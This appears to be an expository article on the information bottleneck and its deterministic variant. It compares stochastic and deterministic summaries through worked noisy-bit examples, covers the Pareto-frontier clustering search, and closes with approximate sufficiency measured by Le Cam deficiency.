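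Matching the whole joint distribution is more demanding than matching expected losses. *On Maximal Ranges of Vector Measures for Subsets* (Dai and Feinberg, 2010) describes extensions to summaries with countably many values and cites a counterexample by Loeb and Sun in which the summary takes values in a continuous range and no function can match it. Matching also fails for some targets. If Y were X itself and the summary were noisy, matching the joint distribution would require f(X) to be random given X, which is impossible because X determines f(X).

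The noisy bits show why atoms matter. The noisy copy of X1 agrees with X2 with probability 0.82, and no function of X1 matches this. The only functions of X1 are X1 itself, which agrees with X2 with probability 0.9, its opposite (0.1) and the two constants (0.5 each).

If the data also include 20 irrelevant fair coin flips, we can read the flips as a binary number and reverse X1 whenever the number is in the lowest tenth of its possible values. This reproduces the noisy copy's joint distribution with X2 to within about one part in a million. Discrete data can therefore come close to the theorem's result if they contain enough fine detail.

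A similar condition appears in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026), whose algorithms produce classifiers that use randomness to make predictions. The paper shows that deterministic classifiers can achieve the same error guarantee when the inputs have a Gaussian distribution. For inputs made of independent fair bits, its proof requires a minimum number of bits that depends on the desired accuracy and confidence. With both tolerances set to 0.01, fewer than 20 bits are enough.

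### When the errors have to vanish

When I(X;T) is a million bits, Li's second bound adds only about 20 bits, but an additive guarantee like this doesn't help when a condition has to hold almost exactly.

Suppose the data are X1 and X2, and we want either one to reveal nearly everything that the summary T says about both. One part of this requirement is that I(T;X2|X1) should be at most some small ε. For a deterministic summary the corresponding error is H(T|X1). If we seed T with a variable Z that is independent of both observations, the average error over the seed is

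H(T|X1,Z) = I(T;X2|X1) + I(Z;X2|T,X1).

The conditional version of Li and El Gamal's lemma guarantees a seed that keeps this below ε + log(ε + 1) + 4 bits, which is about 4 bits for ε = 0.001. Using Li's first bound instead would lower the limit only to about 2 bits, still far above the 0.531 bits of error that a constant achieves for the noisy bits.

The smallest possible H(T|Z) can be much lower than the bound, but it may still be too large. When T is a very noisy copy of a fair bit X, Li and El Gamal's exact formula for two-valued summaries gives a minimum H(T|Z) of about 1.18 times the square root of I(X;T). If I(X;T) is a millionth of a bit, H(T|Z) is at least 0.0012 bits, more than a thousand times as large, and the ratio grows as I(X;T) shrinks. Averaging over seeds therefore can't by itself give an error bound proportional to ε, and proving such a bound for natural latents needs a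 further argument.

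## Why does the information bottleneck prefer stochastic summaries?

*The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) introduced the information bottleneck (IB) as a way to compress signals such as speech. The standard theory of lossy compression requires a distortion measure, which defines how bad each possible error is, and nobody knows the right one for speech. But a transcript shows which features of the sound matter, so the method lets a second variable, the target Y, define what is relevant. It looks for a rule p(t|x) that keeps I(T;Y) high while holding I(X;T) low, and the best such rule is usually stochastic.

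One way to pose the problem is to cap I(X;T) at R bits and ask for the largest possible I(T;Y). The graph of this maximum against R is the IB curve. The more common way is to minimise a single number, the Lagrangian

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

Here β is the number of bits about the data that we will pay for one more bit about the target. (The objective for the deterministic information bottleneck in the previous section puts β on the cost instead, so a large β there corresponds to a small one here.)

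By setting the derivative of the Lagrangian to zero, Tishby and colleagues show that the best rule satisfies

p(t|x) = p(t) exp(−β D_KL[p(y|x) || p(y|t)]) / Z(x,β).

The factor Z(x,β) makes the probabilities for each x add up to 1. The divergence, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), compares the forecast of the target from x with the forecast from t alone. A data value x therefore tends to go to summary values t that give nearly the same forecast, and among those, to the more common ones.

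If two data values have the same posterior for Y, the formula gives them the same probability for each t. An optimal rule therefore depends on the data only through the minimal sufficient statistic S. Armstrong proves this for every rule that minimises the Lagrangian, including rules for continuous data.

### The algorithm and the role of β

The equation doesn't give the rule directly, because p(t) and p(y|t) on the right-hand side depend on the rule itself. Tishby and colleagues solve it by repetition:

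1. Start with any rule p(t|x).
2. Average it over the data to get p(t), the overall frequency of each summary value.
3. Use Bayes' rule to get p(y|t), the forecast that each summary value gives.
4. Put both into the equation to get a new rule, and return to step 2 until the rule stops changing.

In the noisy bits example, let X1 be the data X and X2 the target Y. Suppose β is 2 and the starting rule sets T to X but flips the bit with probability 0.3. T then agrees with the target 66% of the time, and the equation gives a new flip probability of 0.257. The next two rounds give 0.212 and 0.169, and the sequence settles at 0.054. If β is 1.5, the first round gives 0.311, and the flip probability rises to 0.5, where T carries no information.

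The algorithm always converges, but not always to the best rule. If it starts with a flip probability of exactly 0.5, both values of T give the same forecast, and the algorithm stays there whatever β is. Strouse and Schwab found that some starting rules made the algorithm skip a sizable range of solutions with low I(T;Y). *The Information Bottleneck and the Privacy Funnel are NP-hard* (Bruno and Vaccaro, 2026) proves that computing the optimal value is NP-hard, so no fast method can avoid the problem in every case unless P = NP. Even approximating the optimal value very closely is hard.

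Assignments become more deterministic as β grows because β multiplies the divergence inside an exponential. Suppose two summary values are equally common, and one's divergence from x is 0.1 nats smaller. The odds of assigning x to the closer one are 1.1 to 1 with β = 1, 2.7 to 1 with β = 10, and about 22,000 to 1 with β = 100. As β goes to infinity, each data value goes only to summary values with the best available forecast. Strouse and Schwab point out that this limit involves no real compression, since only data values with identical posteriors share a cluster.

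For any finite β, a summary value t that is in use can have p(t|x) = 0 only if the divergence is infinite, which requires some target value to be possible given x but impossible given t. If every target value is possible for every x, this never happens, so every solution is stochastic unless the summary is constant.

### Two kinds of noise

The compression term I(X;T) equals H(T) − H(T|X), the summary's entropy minus its noise. Tishby and colleagues chose I(X;T) over H(T), which "normally is not what we want to minimize", because I(X;T) is the lower limit on the number of bits per message. The next section covers minimizing H(T) instead.

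Some of the noise in IB solutions is useless. In an experiment with 256 data values and 32 target values, Strouse and Schwab found that at small β the algorithm spread each data value over many clusters, so that the summary had more entropy than the data. Yet I(X;T) was close to zero, as it would be for a constant summary. This kind of noise doesn't change the value of the Lagrangian, so we could remove it without loss.

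Blurring the data, by contrast, lowers the Lagrangian. In the noisy-bits example with T = X, flipping T one time in a thousand reduces I(X;T) by 0.0114 bits and loses only 0.0025 bits about the target, a ratio of 4.5 to 1. Flipping it one time in a million gives a ratio of 8.4 to 1. For a small flip probability a, the reduction in I(X;T) is roughly a log(1/a), while the loss is proportional to a, so the ratio grows without limit as a shrinks. Therefore, for any β, however large, some small amount of blurring lowers the Lagrangian.

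The loss is small because the target is already noisy. Someone who knows X assigns probability 0.9 to Y matching it, and the one-in-a-thousand flip lowers this only to 0.8992.

### What a noisy bit can buy

For the noisy bits, we can calculate the entire IB curve. *Bottleneck Problems* (Asoodeh and Calmon, 2020) gives the formula, which Wyner and Ziv had proved as Mrs. Gerber's Lemma. It implies that, for any given value of I(X;T), the best T is a copy of X flipped with a suitable probability.

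The noisy copy with a flip probability of 0.1 is therefore optimal for the amount of information it carries about the input. No other summary with 0.531 bits about the input has more than 0.320 bits about the target, which is what the noisy copy has.

T can also keep 0.531 bits about X if it equals X with probability 0.531 and is otherwise blank. This is an example of time-sharing, which means choosing between two rules with a coin, here "report X" and "report nothing", and recording which one was used. Bruno and Vaccaro prove that the information the combined rule keeps about X is the weighted average of what the two rules keep, and the same argument applies to information about the target. "Report X" keeps 0.531 bits about the target and "report nothing" keeps none, so T keeps 0.531 × 0.531 = 0.282 bits about the target.

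The table compares the two methods at the flip probabilities that are optimal for various values of β.

| β | Chance that T flips X | Bits about the data, I(X;T) | Bits about the target, I(T;Y) | Bits about the target from revealing at random at the same cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.6 | 0.292 | 0.129 | 0.081 | 0.068 |
| 1.81 | 0.1 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.282 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.697 | 0.407 | 0.370 |
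| 3 | 0.006 | 0.949 | 0.517 | 0.504 |
| 5 | 0.00015 | 0.998 | 0.531 | 0.530 |

Revealing X at random always gives 0.531 bits about the target for each bit the summary keeps about X. Flipping X at random has diminishing returns. The first small amount of information kept gives 0.64 bits about the target per bit, so any β below 1/0.64, or about 1.56, gives a constant summary. Once the summary keeps 0.531 bits, the next small amount gives 0.55 bits per bit, and this rate falls towards zero as the summary approaches a full copy of X.

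A deterministic summary must keep either all of X, which takes 1 bit, or nothing. With a limit of 0.531 bits, it therefore carries no information about the target. At β = 1.81, the Lagrangian (lower is better) is −0.048 for the noisy copy, 0 for a constant and 0.038 for X itself.

The advantage of flipping over revealing depends on the kind of noise in the target Y. Suppose Y equals X with probability 0.9 and is otherwise blank, rather than wrong. Both methods then keep 0.9 bits about Y for each bit they keep about X. Asoodeh and Calmon show that this is the least favourable case for flipping, because the IB curve never falls below the line for revealing at random and here coincides with it.

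### Deterministic summaries of long blocks

Deterministic summaries improve when they cover many noisy bits together. Asoodeh and Calmon describe a coding problem in which Alice sees n independent data values and sends Bob a message that is a deterministic function of the whole block. Bob uses the message to forecast the n targets. As n grows, the best such functions approach the IB curve. For the noisy bits, a message of about 0.531 bits per data bit can carry about 0.320 bits of information per target bit.

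The message reproduces a typical block with about one bit in ten wrong, so at any single position it looks like a noisy copy. The randomness now comes from the data, much as it came from continuous data in the theorem of Dvoretzky and colleagues.

Short blocks may not help. For example, the majority value of three data bits has an entropy of 1 bit and carries 0.457 bits about the three targets, less than the 0.531 bits that any one data bit carries alone. The result for long blocks also doesn't give a deterministic summary of one observation, which someone assigning a customer to a cluster needs.

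### When the data determine the target

In many classification problems each input has exactly one correct label, so Y is a function of X. *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that the IB curve then consists of two straight segments. I(T;Y) can't exceed I(X;T) or H(Y), and on the curve it equals the smaller of the two. The curve therefore rises with slope 1 until I(X;T) reaches H(Y), and is flat after that.

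The proof uses a summary that reports Y with probability α and otherwise gives a fixed value. This summary depends on X only through Y, so it has exactly as much information about X as about Y. As α goes from 0 to 1, these summaries cover the whole rising part of the curve.

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the usual way of drawing the curve, which is to minimise the Lagrangian for each β and plot the results. This fails here because the curve is made of straight lines. If β is below 1, the best summary is a constant. At β = 1, every point on the rising line is equally good. For every finite β above 1, the best trade-off is the corner, where T preserves Y and nothing else. Varying β therefore finds only the two ends of the rising line. This helps someone who wants the corner, since almost any β above 1 will find it.

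Noise has no advantage when, for example, X has four equally likely values and Y = X. A deterministic summary T groups the four values, and depending on the grouping it keeps 0, 0.811, 1, 1.5 or 2 bits about X. It keeps the same number of bits about Y, so every deterministic summary is on the curve. Sorting the values into two pairs keeps 1 bit about each variable, and so does revealing X half the time and otherwise leaving T blank. Adding noise still reduces the information T keeps about X, but it reduces the information about Y by the same amount.

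Kolchinsky and colleagues call the randomised solutions "uninteresting". A summary that reports a photograph's exact label 60% of the time and otherwise ignores the photograph can have the same I(X;T) and I(T;Y) as one that merges border collies with golden retrievers, which a user might prefer. Merging border collies with teapots can also give the same values, if the classes are the same size. Neither quantity measures similarity between labels, so being on the IB curve is weak evidence that a summary has found meaningful categories.

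### Squaring the cost

The remedy that Kolchinsky and colleagues propose for the first problem is to maximise

I(T;Y) − λ I(X;T)²,

where λ is the weight on the cost. If the summary spends r bits on the rising line, this equals r − λr², which has a single peak at r = 1/(2λ). Each λ now selects one point, and varying λ covers the line. Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, show that squaring is one of a family of penalties that work. When the shape of the curve is known, they can also calculate the weight that gives a desired cost, which avoids a search over many values.

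These penalties determine how much information a summary should keep, but they don't single out one summary. In the four-value example, λ = 0.5 makes 1 bit optimal, but sorting into pairs and revealing at random still have the same score.

Kolchinsky and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. The summary T was the activity of two hidden units plus Gaussian noise, and they kept the best of 20 runs for each weight on the compression term. With the ordinary Lagrangian, they found only three kinds of solution on the curve: one preserved the digit along with much irrelevant detail, one had a compact cluster for each digit, and one put everything in a single cluster. The switch from ten clusters to one came at a weight of about 0.45, rather than the theoretical value of 1. They attribute the difference to practical details of the optimisation.

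With the squared cost, the number of clusters fell gradually as the weight rose, from ten to six, then three, then one. But the groupings were arbitrary. One solution with three clusters put 1 and 7 in separate clusters and the other eight digits together, and other runs with the same weight grouped the digits differently. The experiment doesn't test whether training would find the randomised solutions, because this network can't produce them. It can only add Gaussian noise to a function of the image, which favours compact clusters.

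Kolchinsky and colleagues' third caveat concerns networks in which each layer depends only on the one before. If such a network classifies every training image correctly, its last layer determines the label, so every earlier layer must too, and all of them carry the full H(Y) bits about it. Later layers may discard more of the image, but they can't give up information about the label to do so, contrary to what *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* had proposed. A later section covers measuring how much of the image a layer keeps.

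The caveats weaken gradually as the target becomes noisier. If the joint distribution is within a small distance ε of one with a deterministic target, Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that the trivial randomised solutions are within about ε log(1/ε) of optimal. In the noisy-bit example, suppose the summary always keeps 0.531 bits of information about X. Flipping then preserves more information about Y than revealing at random does, by 0.0035 bits when the error rate between X and Y is 0.001, 0.018 bits when it is 0.01, and 0.038 bits when it is 0.1.

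### A determined target and a determined summary

Whether the target Y is a function of the data X depends on the problem, but whether the summary T is a function of X depends on the solution, and neither property implies the other. In the four-value example, the data determine the target, yet some optimal summaries are stochastic. In the noisy-bits example, the data do not determine the target, and every optimal summary is stochastic unless it keeps all the information in the data or none of it.

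An informative deterministic summary can also be optimal at a finite β when the target is uncertain. Bruno and Vaccaro construct such cases from graphs. The data are a randomly chosen edge, and the target is one of its two endpoints, chosen by a fair coin flip. They build the graph from overlapping cliques (sets of vertices that are all joined to one another) so that every edge belongs to exactly one of them. If the graph contains no clique larger than these, then at β = 2 an optimal summary deterministically reports which of them the edge belongs to. The earlier argument for blurring does not apply here because most edges rule out most vertices as the target.

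If the graph contains a clique one vertex larger than the blocks, a stochastic rule is strictly better. When the edge belongs to the larger clique, the rule reports that clique with a small probability and the usual block otherwise. The benefit is proportional to this probability, while the harm to the original clusters is proportional to its square, so a small enough probability always gives a net gain. Anyone who could compute the best achievable value could therefore tell whether the larger clique exists. Bruno and Vaccaro use this to prove that the bottleneck problem is NP-hard.

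## What changes when a summary is charged for its entropy?

The information bottleneck charges a summary T for I(X;T), which equals H(T) − H(T|X), so noise in the summary earns a discount. The deterministic information bottleneck (DIB), which Strouse and Schwab proposed, charges for the whole entropy. It looks for the rule p(t|x) that minimises

H(T) − β I(T;Y),

where β has the same meaning as in the ordinary bottleneck. Removing the discount is enough to make the best rule deterministic.

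In the noisy-bits example, with X1 as the data and X2 as the target, the objective being minimized is 0 for a constant summary and 1 − 0.531β for T = X1. The best summary therefore switches directly from a constant to a full copy of X1 at β = 1.88. Under the ordinary bottleneck, the best summary starts to carry information at β = 1.56 and then gradually becomes less noisy as β increases.

### From the soft rule to the hard one

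Strouse and Schwab derive their rule from a family of costs,

H(T) − α H(T|X) − β I(T;Y),

where α is the fraction of the noise that we subtract. Setting α = 1 gives the ordinary bottleneck and α = 0 gives the DIB.

Suppose α is above zero, and we shift a little probability so that the data value x goes to the summary value t more often. Per unit of probability, and leaving out terms that are the same for every t, the three parts of the cost change by

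−log p(t), α log p(t|x), and β D_KL[p(y|x) || p(y|t)].

At the best rule, these must add up to the same total for every t that x can go to. Otherwise, moving probability from one t to another would lower the cost. Solving for p(t|x) gives

p(t|x) = exp((1/α)(log p(t) − β D_KL[p(y|x) || p(y|t)])) / Z(x,α,β),

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With α = 1, this is the equation that Tishby and colleagues found. As α shrinks, the factor 1/α magnifies the differences between the exponents, and in the limit each x goes only to the t that maximises

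log p(t) − β D_KL[p(y|x) || p(y|t)].

For the noisy bits with β = 2, the flip probability is 0.054 at α = 1, about 0.0009 at α = 0.5, and less than one in a million at α = 0.25.

The term log p(t) favours clusters that are already large. If one cluster holds 90% of the data and another 10%, the larger one has an advantage of ln 9, or 2.2 nats. With β = 10, a data value joins the smaller cluster only if that cluster's forecast is more than 0.22 nats closer to the value's own forecast than the larger cluster's is.

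Strouse and Schwab acknowledge in a footnote that this derivation has a gap, because the limit of the best rules need not be the best rule for the limiting objective. Geiger and Amjad close the gap with the convexity argument they use for clustering. H(T) and −β I(T;Y) are both concave functions of the rule, so their sum has a minimum at a corner of the polytope of rules, and every corner is a deterministic rule.

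The corners also explain why Strouse and Schwab could not set α to 0 and look for a point with zero slope. The slope at a corner minimum is usually nonzero, but the cost must not fall in any direction that leads away from the corner. That condition is the hard rule. Every deterministic optimum satisfies it, but so do many rules that are not optimal.

### The algorithm and where it gets stuck

The algorithm alternates between describing the clusters and reassigning the data:

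1. Put each data value in its own cluster.
2. Calculate each cluster's frequency p(t) and its forecast p(y|t).
3. Move each data value to the cluster with the highest value of log p(t) − β D_KL[p(y|x) || p(y|t)].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

This is equivalent to running the ordinary bottleneck algorithm and rounding every assignment to its most likely cluster at each iteration. Strouse and Schwab warn that rounding only once, at the end, usually gives a worse clustering. An empty cluster has log p(t) = −∞, so it can never refill, and the number of clusters in use can never increase.

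The algorithm can get stuck even in the noisy bits example. If it starts with T = X1, the two clusters are the same size and each data value matches its own cluster's forecast perfectly, so neither value changes cluster, however small β is. At β = 1.5 the objective stays at 0.20, although a constant T would lower it to 0. If the algorithm starts with both values in one cluster, they stay there even at β = 5, where T = X1 would lower the objective to −1.66.

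*The information bottleneck and geometric clustering* (Strouse and Schwab, 2017) adds a step for the first problem. When the algorithm stops, this step checks whether merging any two clusters would lower the DIB objective, makes the merger that lowers it most, and resumes the algorithm. In the example with β = 1.5, this correctly merges the two clusters. It does not help with the second problem, which requires a split. *Sparse clustering via the Deterministic Information Bottleneck algorithm* (2026) instead uses many random starts and keeps the result with the most information about the target. That result doesn't always have the lowest DIB objective, because a run that ends with more clusters can have more information but also more entropy.

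### How each method scores on the other's cost

Strouse and Schwab compared the two methods on random joint distributions with 256 about equally likely data values and 32 target values. They drew each forecast p(y|x) from a symmetric Dirichlet distribution and varied its concentration parameter from 0.05 to 20. At the low end, a data value nearly determines the target, and at the high end it gives little information about the target. The DIB algorithm started with every data value in its own cluster. The ordinary algorithm started with 75% of each value's probability on its own cluster and the rest spread randomly over the others.

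The two methods scored almost the same on the ordinary bottleneck's objective, but the ordinary method did far worse on the DIB's objective, especially at small β, where its summaries contained the useless noise described in the previous section. Starting the ordinary method with most of the probability on a single shared cluster reduced the difference but never eliminated it, and those runs also failed to extract all the available information at large β. The DIB algorithm was about two to five times as fast, depending on the convergence threshold.

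The DIB is expected to win on its own cost, because some function of the data always achieves the lowest possible DIB cost. The near tie on the other cost is more informative, but it doesn't hold in general. For the noisy bits with β = 2, the scores are as follows (lower is better).

| Summary | Ordinary cost, I(X;T) − 2 I(T;Y) | DIB cost, H(T) − 2 I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| X1 flipped with probability 0.054 | −0.118 | 0.185 |
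| X1 itself | −0.062 | −0.062 |
| Constant | 0 | 0 |

Here the best deterministic summary reduces the ordinary cost by only about half as much as the best stochastic one. The difference is probably due to the number of data values. 256 values can be grouped in an enormous number of ways, and some groupings can come close to most points on the IB curve, whereas a single bit can only be kept or discarded. The random distributions also had no built-in clusters, and Strouse and Schwab left tests on real data to later work.

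### When entropy is the right price

Entropy is the right penalty when someone stores or sends the summary T and the reader has to recover its exact value from the message alone. The best code then needs between H(T) and H(T) + 1 bits on average, and noise in T adds to that length just as signal does.

Even this assumes that the code must show where each message ends. If something else marks the end, the sender of one fair bit can use an empty message for 0 and a single digit for 1, which averages half a bit. In *Discrete Layered Entropy, Conditional Compression and a Tighter Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, Li (2025) studies a substitute for entropy that approximates the average length of the best such codes and differs from the usual entropy by at most a logarithmic term.

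Entropy overstates the number of bits needed if the receiver only needs some value with the right probabilities given the data. *Channel Simulation and Distributed Compression with Ensemble Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the sender sees x, both sides hold the same random numbers, and the receiver must output a draw from p(t|x). An efficient scheme sends I(X;T) bits plus a logarithmic term, the same form of bound as in the strong functional representation lemma. For long blocks of data values, I(X;T) bits per value are enough.

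Without shared random numbers, long blocks need more bits per value, but the number can still be below the entropy. *Communication Requirements for Generating Correlated Random Variables* (2008) shows that it equals Wyner's common information, which is never less than I(X;T) or more than H(T). The copy of X1 that is wrong one time in ten needs 0.531 bits per value with shared random numbers and 0.873 bits without them. Recovering the sender's exact copy takes 1 bit per value.

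All three penalties are equal for a deterministic summary, so the choice among them affects only how much a summary's noise reduces its penalty. I(X;T) is also the natural penalty when the concern is how much the summary reveals about the data, as in privacy. Entropy is unusable as a penalty for continuous summaries. Strouse and Schwab point out that its continuous version can fall to minus infinity, so the summary with the smallest penalty would always put everything at a single point.

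### How much a deterministic summary can keep

Asoodeh and Calmon compare the best deterministic summary with the best stochastic one on the same budget. Let IB(R) be the most information about Y that any summary with I(X;T) ≤ R can have, and let dIB(R) be the most that a function of X with entropy at most R can have. Both face the same limit, because I(X;T) = H(T) for a function of the data. If X has N possible values and R is in bits, their lemma states that

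dIB(R) ≥ ((2^R − 1)/N) × I(X;Y).

IB(R) is at most I(X;Y), so the best deterministic summary keeps at least a fraction (2^R − 1)/N of the information that the best stochastic summary keeps.

The proof gives each data value a score, p(x) times the divergence of p(y|x) from the overall distribution p(y). The scores add up to I(X;Y). With M = 2^R clusters, each of the M − 1 highest-scoring values gets its own cluster, and all the others go in the last one. The M − 1 highest of the N scores make up at least (M − 1)/N of the total, and the last cluster can't contribute a negative amount. M clusters have at most log M = R bits of entropy, so the summary stays within the entropy limit.

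This proof works only if 2^R is a whole number, and for other budgets the lemma can fail. For the noisy bits with R = 0.531, the lemma guarantees 0.118 bits of information about the target, but only a constant fits that budget, and a constant carries no information. The lemma holds if 2^R is rounded down to a whole number.

The guarantee is usually weak. With 256 data values and a budget of 4 bits, it is only 15/256, or about 6%, of the information. It excludes anything the last cluster reveals, and it has to hold even when the scores are nearly equal.

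Actual summaries often keep much more information than the lemma guarantees. In the earlier shop example, with its three kinds of customer, the lemma guarantees a third of the 0.381 bits available on a budget of 1 bit. The grouping in the proof puts the most likely buyers in their own cluster and keeps 0.350 bits, or 92%.

When the target has only two values, there is a better guarantee that doesn't depend on how many values the data can take. A bound that Asoodeh and Calmon take from earlier work implies that if the target is a fair bit and the data carry 0.531 bits about it, a little over 200 clusters are always enough to keep 90% of that information.

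### A cap on entropy is different from a price

If a summary's entropy is capped rather than penalized at a fixed rate per bit, a stochastic summary can be better than any deterministic one. With a cap of 0.8 bits, the only function of X1 allowed is a constant, which carries no information about X2. A stochastic summary T that is 0 whenever X1 is 0, and 1 with probability 0.486 when X1 is 1, has an entropy of 0.8 bits and carries 0.165 bits about X2.

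Kolchinsky and colleagues find the same behaviour when the target is a function of the data. Every way of grouping the target's values gives a summary whose information about the target equals the summary's own entropy, which is the maximum possible. There are only countably many such groupings, so at entropies between those of the groupings, the best summaries are stochastic and fall short of this maximum. The curve of maximum information against entropy therefore rises in steps, unlike the straight line of the ordinary bottleneck.

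Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, study the version with a cap but allow only deterministic summaries. They aim to find the whole Pareto frontier, which contains every function of the data that no other function beats on both entropy and information. Most earlier methods missed much of this frontier because they minimised the Lagrangian H(T) − β I(T;Y) for various β.

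Two independent pairs of noisy bits show why. The data are the first bit of each pair, and the target is the second bit of each. There are 15 ways to group the four data values, and the frontier has five points up to symmetry.

| What the summary reports | Entropy H(T) | Bits about the target, I(T;Y) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Whether both bits are 1 | 0.811 | 0.397 |
| The first bit | 1 | 0.531 |
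| The first bit, and the second if the first is 1 | 1.5 | 0.797 |
| Both bits | 2 | 1.062 |

If we plot information against entropy, summaries with the same Lagrangian cost lie on a straight line with slope 1/β. Minimising the cost selects the points on the highest such line. Four of the five points lie on one line with slope 0.531, so for every β except 1.88 the method selects only "nothing" or "both bits". The second summary in the table lies below that line, so no β selects it, even though it is the best deterministic summary within a budget of 0.9 bits.

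Kolchinsky and colleagues propose squaring the entropy, as they did with I(X;T), and maximising I(T;Y) − λ H(T)². They show that when the data determine the target, this separates points that the ordinary Lagrangian can't. In the two-pair example the data don't determine the target, but varying λ in the squared version still yields all five deterministic summaries. The summary that never maximises the ordinary Lagrangian maximises the squared version for λ between 0.39 and 0.60. Squaring won't work for every frontier, because a point can lie too far below its neighbours for any such penalty to select it.

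### Searching for the whole frontier

Tan and colleagues search the groupings directly. Their algorithm, the Pareto Mapper, starts with each data value in its own cluster and tries every merger of two clusters. It calculates the entropy and information of each result and updates the current frontier, the list of the best groupings found so far. It always explores further mergers from a grouping on the current frontier, and explores them from a grouping at distance d from it with probability e^(−d/ε). Some points on the frontier can be reached only through groupings that are not on it, so a search with ε = 0 can miss them. A very large ε makes the search exhaustive.

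They tested the method on the English alphabet. Each data point was one of 27 characters (the letters and the space), and the target was the character that follows it. The frequencies came from 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text. The most prominent point on the frontier separates the space from all the letters, and another separates the vowels from most of the consonants.

The letter q also gets its own cluster in many of the best groupings, because u almost always follows it. Separating a rare letter adds little entropy, at most 0.011 bits for a character that makes up one in a thousand. If the number of clusters is limited instead, as it would be for fixed-length labels, a cluster for q counts as much toward the limit as one for the space character, and the best groupings usually don't separate q.

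Tan and colleagues checked the algorithm against the true frontier by merging the 27 characters into 10 groups and then evaluating all 115,975 ways to cluster those groups. The frontier had 94 points.

| Method | Points reported | Points actually on the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Pareto Mapper, ε = 0.01 | 94 | 94 |
| Pareto Mapper, ε = 0 | 91 | 88 |
| Iterative algorithm for the Lagrangian | 9 | 9 |
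| k-means, two versions | 10 each | 3 and 2 |

Every clustering the iterative algorithm found was good, so the algorithm is a reasonable choice for someone who needs a single summary. But it missed 85 of the 94 points. A summary can also change abruptly when β changes slightly, because the solution jumps over all the points in between.

The search is practical only for small problems. On random distributions, its running time grew roughly as the fifth power of the number of data values, which limited Tan and colleagues to about 50 values. The size of the frontier grew roughly as the square of that number, but it can be far larger in the worst case. If the target equals the data and the probabilities are irregular enough that no two groupings have the same entropy, every grouping is on the frontier.

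No fast method is known for finding even one optimal clustering when the target has more than two values. Tan and colleagues note that in certain limits the DIB is equivalent to k-means clustering, which is NP-hard. Bruno and Vaccaro's hardness proof doesn't transfer directly to the DIB, because it relies on a stochastic rule beating a deterministic one, and that advantage depends on the discount for noise.

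### Choosing one point

A frontier with dozens of points does not determine which summary to use. Strouse and Schwab suggest choosing the clustering that stays optimal over the widest range of β. This clustering appears as a sharp kink in the curve of information against entropy. In their tests on points in a plane, drawn from three equally spaced clusters, the three-cluster solution had by far the largest kink.

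Tan and colleagues give a case where this test fails. They take the 16 whole numbers below 40 that share no factor with 40 except 1, multiply two of them, and keep the remainder after dividing by 40. The task is to summarise each number so that the two summaries predict the result. The natural solutions sort the numbers into 2, 4 or 8 classes of equal size, so that the classes of the two numbers determine the class of the result. These summaries have 1, 2 and 3 bits of entropy, and every bit is relevant to the result, so they lie on a straight line with no kink, although they clearly stand out from their neighbours on the full frontier.

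The same experiment with 16 matrices gave an identical frontier, even though the order of multiplication matters for the matrices but not for the numbers. Entropy and information depend only on how probable the clusters are and how well they predict, so two problems with different structures can have the same frontier.

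## How short can an approximately sufficient statistic be?

The number of heads in 1,000 flips takes about 10 bits to store, but rounding it to 6 bits keeps 97% of its information about the coin's bias. For a large number n of observations governed by d unknown parameters, rounding roughly halves the summary, from about d log n bits to about (d/2) log n. How much rounding is acceptable depends on how we measure approximate sufficiency, and two measures are common.

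### Lost information and deficiency

One measure is the lost information, I(X;Y|T) = I(X;Y) − I(T;Y), which is zero for an exactly sufficient summary.

The other is Le Cam's deficiency, which concerns how well someone who has only T could imitate the original data. That person produces an artificial data set from T by some rule, which may use random numbers but not Y. For each target value y, we compare the distribution of the artificial data with the true distribution p(x|y). The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. The deficiency is

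min over rebuilding rules of max over y of TV(artificial data given y, real data given y).

*Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) gives Le Cam's theorem on how deficiency affects decisions. If every loss is between 0 and 1 and the deficiency is below ε, then any decision rule based on X has a counterpart based on T whose expected loss is less than ε higher, whatever the value of Y. *Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (2025) points out that the direction of the deficiency matters. T can always be produced from X without error, so being able to do this doesn't show how much T preserves.

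In the noisy-bits example, let X1 be the data and X2 the target. A constant summary loses all 0.531 bits and has a deficiency of 0.4, because the best imitation of X1 is a fair coin flip, which matches X2 50% of the time, while X1 matches it 90% of the time. A copy of X1 that is wrong one time in ten loses 0.211 bits and has a deficiency of 0.08, which is also the increase in the error rate when someone guesses X2 from the copy rather than from X1.

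The rebuilding rule often has to be random even when T is deterministic. The number of heads in three coin flips is a deterministic statistic with zero deficiency. But to rebuild the flips from a count of one head, we have to choose at random among HTT, THT and TTH. If we always chose the same sequence for each count, we would never produce four of the eight possible sequences, which for a fair coin is an error of 0.5. The random choice only replaces discarded detail that is irrelevant to the coin's bias, so someone who only wants to estimate the bias can skip the rebuilding.

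### How the two measures are related

Suppose T is a function of X and we rebuild the data by drawing from p(x|t). For each y, consider the KL divergence of the real data's distribution from that of the rebuilt data. Its average over Y is exactly I(X;Y|T), the information about Y lost by keeping only T. By Pinsker's inequality, the average total variation distance is at most the square root of 0.35 times this loss in bits. For example, if the loss is 0.01 bits, the average distance is at most 0.06.

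This controls the average over Y, but the deficiency depends on the worst case. Suppose a disease affects one person in a million and a test X detects it perfectly. A constant summary loses only 0.00002 bits about whether a person has the disease, but its deficiency is 0.5, because any single distribution is at least 0.5 in total variation from either a certain positive or a certain negative result. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) notes that fixing the probabilities of Y in advance gives a different criterion from Le Cam's. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) defines a deficiency with these probabilities fixed, using KL divergence in place of total variation.

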